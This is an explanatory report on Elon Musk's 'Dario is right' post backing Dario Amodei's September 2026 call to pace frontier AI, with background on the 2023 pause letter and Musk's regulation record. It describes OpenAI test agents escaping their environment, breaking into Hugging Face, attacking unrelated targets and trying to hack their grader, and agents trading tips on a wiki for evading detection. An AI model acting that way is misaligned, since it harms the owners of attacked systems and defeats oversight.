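# Elon Musk's support for the September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

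## What did Amodei propose in September 2026, and what did Altman accept?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to improve its most capable models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan for doing so. Within hours Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Musk wrote nothing else in the post, so its meaning depends on what Amodei had asked for.

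Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and xAI makes Grok. The three companies compete to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Their leaders have a long and mostly bad history with one another. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now calls its chief executive "Scam Altman", and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI arguing that Altman was commercialising AI too fast, as Ough (2026) recounts in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* Musk founded xAI in 2023. It has belonged to SpaceX, his rocket company, since February 2026, and some news outlets now call it SpaceXAI.

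The essay came at the end of a bad week for the industry. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". It reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger responded by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. OpenAI had also delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

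### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei opens with the benefits he expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He then lists risks he has written about before: losing control of AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Anthropic had responded to those risks by spending heavily on safety while continuing to compete, on the theory that a careful, commercially successful company will push its rivals to be careful too. Amodei still holds that theory but no longer thinks it is enough. He wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he gives two reasons for changing his mind.

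One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development by doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to this process, both at Anthropic and elsewhere. He worries that as each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, the work of understanding and controlling them may not keep pace. He writes that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all".

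His other reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Without being asked, a group of them escaped from their controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei described the agents as behaving like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the grader that was scoring them.

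Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to twelve months, a much more capable swarm that is no better aligned than this one could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

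Amodei presents that date as his own worry, and anyone who doubts the acceleration has reason to doubt the date too. The misbehaviour is harder to dismiss as one company's mistake, because Amodei points to similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Nolan describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection.

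Amodei thinks earlier proposals to slow down, going back to 2023, lacked a good use for the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, which makes them worth studying. He believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a great deal if a slowdown gave researchers even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

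### The three steps

Amodei's plan would first require each frontier AI company to give a team of outside safety assessors, whom he calls embedded evaluators, lasting, employee-like access. He names METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training processes that produce them. He takes the idea partly from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

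Anthropic committed to taking this step unilaterally and immediately. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of the internal risk staff. Nolan adds that they may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. That right matters because, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He also wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same as Anthropic.

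The next step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This is the part of the plan that would slow development, and no company can carry it out alone. A developer that slows down while its rivals do not loses ground to them, so each has a reason to keep going even though all of them may prefer a slower race. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers the time they need without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

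The legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so two companies that agree on how fast to improve their products may be breaking it, whatever their motive. Amodei therefore asks Washington for a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would only have to permit the safety talks, not join them. In November, Amodei went further and published a set of proposed principles for AI legislation.

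In the last step, global coordination, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states where possible. They would have to take seriously how hard it is to verify that those states comply. Nolan reports that Amodei would begin with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The three steps need not happen strictly in this order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

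Constantin objects that Amodei leaves out Europe, where much of what Amodei describes has been law since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run documented adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The objection counters any suggestion that safety duties for frontier companies are new, but it is weaker against the plan as a whole, because those four duties don't limit how fast a company may improve its models or put outside staff in its offices.

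### How pacing differs from a pause

The phrase predates Amodei's proposal. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Amodei links to the letter and gives his own definition of pacing, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models, but they would have to take adequate time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would have to confirm that they had done so.

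A pause, by contrast, halts the training of systems above some level for a set time, so anyone with enough information can say whether a company is observing it. Pacing sets no such level. Amodei's definition depends on the word "adequate", and people can disagree in good faith about how much time is adequate for a given model. The definition also doesn't require a company to stop buying chips or building data centres, so a developer could expand as fast as it liked and still say, without contradicting itself, that it favoured pacing.

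Others have tried to define pacing more precisely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' letter, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition includes a threshold and a date, so it could in principle be binding. It also moves pacing some way back towards a pause, since a regulator enforcing it would sometimes have to tell a company that it may not build a model yet.

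Some parts of Amodei's plan are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Embedded evaluators know whether they are in the building and have access to training, and they can say so publicly. A limit on the rate of progress can't be checked until companies agree on how to measure progress and where to set the limit, and some forms of that agreement need government support. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, which seems right, but companies must first make such a commitment. On 12 September Anthropic had committed to letting evaluators in, which a company could do in full without delaying any of its models.

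### Altman's reply

Altman answered the same day in a short post on X, which Wheatley (2026) reproduces in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He agreed only in principle, without attaching a limit, date or condition. He also called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and made a pledge that outsiders can hold him to, writing that "we will do the same".

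Altman had shown signs of favoring a slower pace before he agreed in principle. The Hugging Face breach had involved OpenAI's own agents, and he had described it as the first security breach he felt "viscerally". Axios reported in July that the breach led OpenAI to pause its own model training. Altman later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities. In September he said so again, this time in support of a rival. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree on anything, endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span.

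Two days after the essay, Altman went a little further on coordination, saying that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) describes these events in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

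The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety fears are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and a public response to it as the acceptance. Altman's post alone seems like weak evidence of a deal to slow down, since it specifies no rate or model. The weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed may be more awkward for the companies. Either way, the suit shows that the legal risk Amodei described was real and extends to companies whose leaders only agreed in public.

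On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, whose staff would work as "embedded assessors". Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four were well chosen and was glad that OpenAI had brought them in voluntarily, but he too concluded that they lacked the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later promise, the White House Accord, a voluntary one-page safety pact that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. Mowshowitz took the company's silence about Altman's post as a sign that it was retreating from the stronger commitment, though he hoped the pilot would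 lead to it.

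## What did Musk say, and what did he leave unsaid?

### The post and its timing

Musk posted "Dario is right" on X, his own social network, in response to Amodei's essay. Wheatley describes this as a response to Amodei's post sharing the essay, while 虎嗅网's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes it as a repost with the three words added. Either way, his followers could see the essay he was referring to, and most would have taken him to agree with it.

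Musk didn't say which part of Amodei's essay he had in mind. The essay runs to 3,800 words, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, and a reader could accept what Amodei writes about the dangers while rejecting his plan for a slower pace.

News outlets disagree about whether Musk or Altman replied first. Wheatley puts Musk first, and so does 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a Chinese report from the next morning. 虎嗅网 puts Altman first, and so does Brewster's *'Dario is right'* (2026), a Yahoo News report from the same afternoon.

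The timestamps don't establish whether Musk posted before or after Altman. X builds the time of posting into each post's ID number, which puts Altman's reply at 16:30 UTC, or 12:30 pm in New York. None of the four accounts gives the time of Musk's post. The web address of Brewster's report, which quotes Musk, seems to contain a time of 18:20 UTC, so Musk had probably posted by 2:20 pm in New York. He could have posted before Altman or up to about two hours after. Brewster wrote closest to the event, so his order of events deserves a little more weight.

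Readers can infer less from Musk's brevity if he posted before Altman, because Altman's promise to admit evaluators was not yet there to match. If Musk posted second, he may have seen the promise and chosen not to match it.

### Beside Altman's reply

Altman's reply was short too, but he committed OpenAI to something in it.

| | Altman | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Whom he agrees with | Amodei | Amodei |
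| What he agrees with | That "we need to pace the frontier" | Unspecified |
| His own company | OpenAI has discussed the subject for weeks | No mention of xAI |
| Outside evaluators | A great idea, and OpenAI will do the same | No mention |
| A rate, limit or date | None | None |
| Next steps | "More to share soon" | None |
| The other rival | No mention of Musk | No mention of Altman |

Musk and Altman were equally vague about the rate of progress, which is central to pacing. They differed most over evaluators. Critics later compared OpenAI's assessor programme with Altman's wording, but Musk had said nothing specific enough about evaluators for them to judge xAI by.

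Musk also agreed only with Amodei. Praise for Altman would have been surprising given their feud, but its absence is relevant to how the news spread. Amodei and Altman had no joint proposal for Musk to support.

### How the press reported it

Reporters could reasonably write that day that Musk "backs" the call to slow down, because he was responding to an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Wheatley and Murphy both reported his support in their headlines. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) is more careful, saying that Altman and Musk "quickly chimed in" to agree with Amodei's assessment. A person can agree about the danger without accepting the remedy, and Musk's own explanation two days later was close to that.

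Musk expressed agreement in his post but didn't ask anyone to do anything. Other reporters presented his agreement as part of a campaign. Murphy opened by describing three chief executives as "publicly calling for a global slowdown". Brewster wrote that the three had announced their belief that the industry needs to slow down. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Musk had joined Amodei and Altman in asking the industry to slow down.

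A Korean report published by the news site Insight on 13 September, *AI 개발 너무 빠르다... 앤트로픽·오픈AI·구글 딥마인드까지 속도 조절 한목소리* (이, 2026), went further still. Its headline describes Anthropic, OpenAI and even Google DeepMind as speaking "with one voice" on 속도 조절, or speed control, a phrase closer to Amodei's "pacing" than the English "slowdown" is. The summary beneath it is less exact. It says the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX reached an agreement (합의) on controlling the speed of development, but 합의 normally means that parties have settled something between them. The word 동의, which means agreeing with what someone else has said, would have suited Musk's post better. The summary uses 동의 for the industry's response to outside verification, which it describes as unanimous, but Musk had not mentioned verification.

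Sharing a competitor's view is different from making a deal with that competitor, and the difference matters in the consumers' antitrust suit, which names xAI. Musk's three words contain no terms of a deal.

Chinese and Israeli reporters also grouped the men together. The headline of 黄 (2026), *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*, describes Altman and Musk as stepping on AI's brakes at the same time. The article covers Musk's response to the essay in one short sentence, which says that he agreed too. It then details the common ground between Amodei and Altman, including on evaluators, China and commercial pressure, without mentioning Musk. 凤凰网 described three "deadly enemies" joining forces to call for a slowdown. In Israel, אדלסון (2026), in *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, placed Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, alongside Altman and Amodei. That grouping accurately reflects the general mood,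 but it could easily lead a reader to think that all four had signed up to the same plan.

By 20 September some of the coverage had turned sceptical. The Korean business daily Financial News ran *세계 최강 AI 기업이 주장하는 AI 감속론, 진정성 의문* (이, 2026), whose headline questions whether the world's strongest AI companies are sincere in arguing for a slowdown.

### Trump rejects the idea

The week before the essay was published, President Donald Trump told reporters that he had no concerns at all about AI causing human extinction, according to 凤凰网. Within two days of publication, he told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, Stanciuc reported.

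Trump went further on 14 September, when he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker. According to 虎嗅网, Trump told the audience that robots would not take over the world and that the recent talk of losing control of AI was all a hoax. He added that China would be happiest if worries about risk made the United States slow down. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI developers train their models on, told him he was right and that "we" would not let that happen, and the audience applauded.

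*Dario Is Right*, a newsletter essay (Grech, 2026), quotes two more of Trump's remarks from the same day. Trump called the premise of Amodei's proposal a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump's hostility did more damage to some parts of Amodei's plan than to others. An AI company can let evaluators into its offices without asking the White House. But Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could agree on the rate of progress, and a president who regards the whole worry as a hoax has little reason to support one. International agreements would also depend on him.

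### What Musk said he had meant

Musk spoke at the All-In Summit on the same day as Trump's call. He joined from Memphis, where he was helping install chips for xAI and living in an Airstream trailer. A Fortune headline that week called the work xAI's biggest expansion yet.

The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published an abridged, translated transcript by 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. The interviewer asks Musk whether he thought Amodei was right about the potential harms or the regulatory solution, which his post had left unclear. Musk chose the harms. He explained that by "right" he had meant that AI is now very dangerous and that developers have to do better on safety, because otherwise the risk could grow exponentially as models improve. He added that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying their own models were very dangerous, and that the public should believe them.

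When asked directly about his post two days later, Musk did not say that AI companies should slow down. His answer is the best evidence of what the post meant, and it suggests that he endorsed Amodei's account of the problem but not his proposed solution. Headlines saying he backed a slowdown were reasonable guesses on 12 September, but they fit his own explanation poorly.

Musk also told the interviewer that he had tried to clarify the post on X and that the follow-up had drawn far less attention. Just before that, in the Chinese version, he says he had perhaps said more than he should have. This could be a mistranslation, since he had posted only three words and then tried to explain them, so he is more likely to have regretted saying too little. If so, the Chinese wording wrongly suggests that he was retreating from his support for Amodei, when he was trying to express it more fully.

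Musk treated the risk as serious. He urged people to read the details of the Hugging Face breach. By his account, the agents kept up their attack for a week and gained administrator access to OpenAI's servers before OpenAI noticed. He concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions. When an interviewer asked how AI could get from hacking computers to killing everyone, Musk said it might take control of military systems. The interviewer objected that those systems are not connected to the internet, and Musk replied that they presumably still receive software updates.

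### Rival testing in place of a slower pace

Musk proposed that developers let competitors run their own safety tests on each new model before its release. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reports that he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies as participants. The tests could check whether a model would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, or would deliberately deceive people.

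Musk mainly argued against "grading your own homework", meaning companies testing their own models. He said developers stop seeing their own mistakes, as writers do when proofreading. A developer may also tune a model to pass familiar tests without making it safer, which would be harder if the tests came from several companies. An interviewer asked whether competitors would use the testing access to steal from one another. Musk thought attempts to copy a model's abilities would show up in the logs, and he suggested making the testing tools open source.

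Musk wanted the companies to start at once, without waiting for governments. He cited the American film industry, which set up its own age ratings when threatened with government censorship. He acknowledged that more regulation might be necessary later and that Congress might eventually create a regulator.

Mutual testing would work differently from pacing, although International Business Times presents Musk's proposal as part of an effort to pace frontier development. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see a model during training, while Musk's testers would see it when it was nearly ready for release. They could warn of problems, but Musk described no power to block a launch. A bad result might delay one product while its developer went on training the next. Testing before release would also come too late to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's own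 tests. The scheme's advantage is that the testers would have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard for them, although the same reason might tempt them to exaggerate their findings.

Musk proposed review by rival labs before Amodei's essay appeared, so the proposal was not a response to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk made the proposal in a July interview with *The Economist*, with government stepping in only as a last resort. Musk also wanted the leading companies then to hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Amodei's essay seems to have given him a larger audience for a plan he already had.

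The proposal named xAI, which the post had not, but it was not a commitment. Musk said what all the companies should do together, and he didn't offer to open Grok to outside testers first, as Anthropic had done with its own offices.

### Did Musk and Altman go quiet?

On 17 September Grech wrote that neither Musk nor Altman had "said a word since" in defence of the position they had taken, and called this cowardice. The claim of silence was wrong about both men. Musk had spent part of a widely watched interview on 14 September arguing that AI is very dangerous and that people should believe the developers who say so. Altman had proposed ways to slow AI development, which אדלסון reported on the same day. They included a "safety case" (a documented argument that a model is safe) before companies train more powerful models, outside evaluators, and uniform rules for the largest companies.

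Grech's claim about the president is better supported. In the transcript that 李 published, Musk doesn't mention Trump or respond to his charge, made at the same conference on the same day, that the danger is a hoax. Musk contradicted Trump on the substance, but he didn't defend a slower pace, the part of Amodei's essay that Trump had attacked most directly.

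## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and what did Musk do after signing it?

In March 2023, Musk signed an earlier call to slow AI development, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that set out terms. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Musk had registered his own AI company less than two weeks before the date on the letter.

### The terms of the letter

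The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the companies couldn't arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

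The letter asked labs and independent experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It asked policymakers to work on new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and the tracking of large stocks of compute, meaning the chips and electric power used to train and run AI models. It did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or to stop AI research in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, says that only a very small pool of developers could train a model more powerful than GPT-4.

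OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast their compute grows. The signatories replied, "That point is now." This passage of the letter is close to what Amodei later called pacing.

The letter's weakest term was its threshold, which was set at systems more powerful than GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. The Future of Life Institute answered that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover training runs above some amount. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so outsiders could not have said where the line fell, and a verifiable pause would have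 depended on disclosures from the company it restricted most. Two years later, OpenAI (2025) disclosed in a court filing that GPT-4 had used 67 times the training compute of GPT-3.

*AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,000 signatures on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. The institute's page now shows 31,810. The early list was unreliable because pranksters had added some people who never signed, but Musk has confirmed his signature several times.

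### Musk's ties to the institute

Musk had supported the Future of Life Institute almost from its start. In January 2015 he gave it $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Hendrix describes the institute as "funded and advised by Elon Musk".

Some early coverage overstated Musk's importance to the Future of Life Institute. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". The institute's *Finances* names the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a large gift in 2021, as its biggest donor by far. The institute now refuses money from any company trying to build human-level AI, and lists Musk's among them.

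Musk did not write the letter either. The institute says that its staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories learned of the text only when they were asked to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in the drafting. The institute has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's lawyers, who had good reason to call Musk the author, alleged only that he "noisily supported" the moratorium.

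### The founding of xAI

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | The letter becomes public with Musk's signature |
| 14 April | The Nevada filing comes to light |
| 17 April | Musk describes a planned rival to ChatGPT on Fox News |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
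| 22 September | Six months have passed since the date on the letter |
| Early November | xAI releases the first Grok |

The incorporation date comes from the state filing described in Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The filing lists Musk as the sole director and Jared Birchall, who manages his personal wealth, as secretary, and it authorises the sale of 100 million shares. The date the letter became public is nearly as certain, because Perrigo (2023) published *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* at 12:01 a.m. New York time on 29 March.

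Musk set up xAI before he signed the pause letter, but several accounts reverse or blur the order. AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) gives the right date for the company but reports that Musk founded it "despite recently calling for" a pause. In live updates reproduced in techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a reporter covering the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI wrote that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI. Businessworld had the order right in April 2023. The order matters because the wrong one allows a more charitable account, in which Musk asked for a pause, saw that nobody would stop and reluctantly joined the race.

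In April, Silicon Republic relayed a Business Insider report that Musk had recently bought about 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI models, for one of Twitter's two remaining data centres. Business Insider's source took the purchase as a sign that he was committed, since Twitter had little other reason to spend so much. The report doesn't establish whether he bought the chips before or after he signed the letter. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that he was planning a start-up to rival OpenAI.

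Musk soon confirmed the plan himself, telling the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would start what he called "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. xAI was publicly announced in July, according to OpenAI's court filing. Grok reached a limited number of users in November, just over seven months after the letter.

### What became of the pause

No leading developer agreed to stop, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to the idea. He said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that", Fortune (2023) reported on 31 March. He also called it a collective action problem and guessed that the letter was meant to start a conversation.

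Others who took AI's dangers seriously also objected to the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year so he could warn about AI, argued that if American researchers stopped, the research would happen in China. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI start-up Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable". Mollman (2023) collected these objections in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*.

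On 22 September, six months after the date on the letter, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI. The letter had some effect on politics. UNESCO used it to press governments to adopt its ethical principles for AI, and in the same week an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases. Neither step delayed the training of a model.

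Tegmark saw the same prisoner's dilemma that would face Amodei's plan in 2026. In an interview carried by AIPressRoom, he said that the heads of the leading labs were worried themselves, but that any who paused alone would give way to "someone who doesn't want to pause". He concluded that only governments could bring about a pause, by forcing everyone to stop together.

### Musk's account of why he signed

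Musk first explained his signature on 16 June 2023, at the VivaTech conference in France. He said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to say for the record that he thought there should be one. In November, after Grok's release, a user on X pointed out that he had backed the letter and then launched his own model. Musk replied that he had signed knowing it was "futile" and wanted to be on record as recommending a pause, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*.

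Musk was more dismissive under oath at the 2026 trial. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed his new company when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. That is true, but it doesn't explain why he didn't disclose the company.

Musk's June and November accounts agree, which counts in their favour, but he gave both after the pause had failed, so they are weak evidence of what he expected in March. If he was sure that nobody would stop, he can't have been relying on the letter to hold OpenAI back, but he also signed it without expecting to have to hold back himself.

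### Did he want time to catch up?

In April 2025, in counterclaims to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI alleged that he had "quietly created" xAI and, days later, backed a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, especially Musk, caught up. The suspicion long predated the lawsuit. Parr, a technology commentator, had called Musk's motives for signing suspect, citing a report in The Information that he was working on a competitor to ChatGPT. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, criticised him for endorsing a pause while hiring an AI team.

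The dates support part of this. Musk had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI when he signed, and he didn't declare it. The threshold also happened to suit him, because a developer with no model near GPT-4 could have spent the six months buying chips, recruiting and training models up to that level, while OpenAI could not have trained a successor to GPT-4.

OpenAI overstates the secrecy. The Nevada filing was public, and reporters found it within about five weeks. The Information had already written about Musk's plans. OpenAI also alleges that Musk recruited researchers in the months before July by promising to build a rival, and that his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI without mentioning the new company. OpenAI makes these claims as Musk's opponent in a bitter lawsuit, and the dates alone can't confirm them.

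The dates give less support to the idea that a pause would have let Musk catch up. A six-month pause from the letter's date would have ended on 22 September 2023, about six weeks before xAI released Grok. At release, Grok scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests, so the pause would have narrowed the gap without closing it. The Future of Life Institute similarly argued that six months was too short for foreign competitors to catch up. However, the letter asked for "at least" six months, and a newcomer would have welcomed any narrowing of the gap.

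Tegmark found the accusation funny and told Reuters, "This is not about one company." A more substantial defence is that the signatories proposed a joint pause that would include all the key developers, and none of them promised to stop alone. A signatory who kept developing AI until there was a joint pause was therefore not a hypocrite. Musk did nothing wrong in 2023 on the letter's literal terms, since founding a company and buying chips were allowed and the first Grok was below the threshold.

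Tegmark's defence, that a business would be ruined if it stopped while its rivals carried on, works better for companies that were already competing. In March 2023 xAI had no product or customers to lose, so Musk could have stayed out of what the signatories called a "dangerous race". He entered it, arguing that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer than the ones his rivals were making. He may have been sincere, but this was an argument for building another model, after he had signed a letter in favour of waiting.

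The dates show that Musk had an undeclared conflict of interest, but not that he signed because of it. He had been funding research on AI's risks since 2015, long before xAI existed, and he could have both believed in the pause and seen that it would benefit him.

### Amodei's verdict on the 2023 letter

In his 2026 essay, Amodei links to the letter and writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then". He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to make good use of the extra time, and he compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes the case has changed because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

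His argument is convincing about laboratory research, because it is hard to study misbehaviour that models don't yet show. But there were already early signs of it in 2023, when the institute, in its answers to critics, cited OpenAI's own finding that GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

Amodei is less fair to the rest of the letter. The signatories wanted to use the time to work on common safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators, none of which required a dangerous model to experiment on. Two of the three steps in Amodei's own plan are similar. The institute conceded, though, that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

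Musk has now backed both proposals, signing the first and posting "Dario is right" about the second, though he later narrowed his agreement to the danger. If the post endorsed Amodei's whole essay, it would also endorse his view that the pause Musk asked for in 2023 made little sense. Grech calls the post "the same reflex in miniature" as the signature and argues that it had no downside for Musk. The signature eventually did, because it gave OpenAI's lawyer something to question him about in court. In 2023 Musk endorsed a pause of a specific length, a threshold and a role for governments if companies refused, and his 2026 post contained nothing comparable.

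## What else has Musk said and done about slowing or regulating AI?

Musk has warned about AI in public since 2014, and for the first ten years he usually concluded that governments should regulate it. He has supported slowing the whole industry less often and less steadily. He is not known to have delayed a more capable AI system of his own for safety while his competitors kept going.

### Calls for regulation, 2014 to 2024

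In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entis's *Elon Musk* (2014). That October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and proposed national and international oversight of AI research. Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) quotes his comparison of AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water. Musk had already put money into AI research, which he said he did to keep "an eye on what's going on", not expecting commercial products from it, according to Silicon UK.

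Three months later he made his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the institute used the gift to fund 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

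In July 2017 Musk told US governors at a meeting of the National Governors Association that regulators normally act only after people have been hurt and the public has complained for years, and that this would be too late for AI. He wanted a regulator that would first learn what companies were building, and could then tell all of them to slow down if it wasn't convinced their work was safe. He argued that no company would slow down alone, because its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that finding out should be the regulator's first job.

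He made a similar proposal in 2018, telling the journalist Kara Swisher that a government committee should spend a year or two "gaining insight" before it wrote any rules. He doubted this would happen, according to The Verge Today. In February 2020 he tweeted that governments should regulate every organisation developing advanced AI, including Tesla, his car company.

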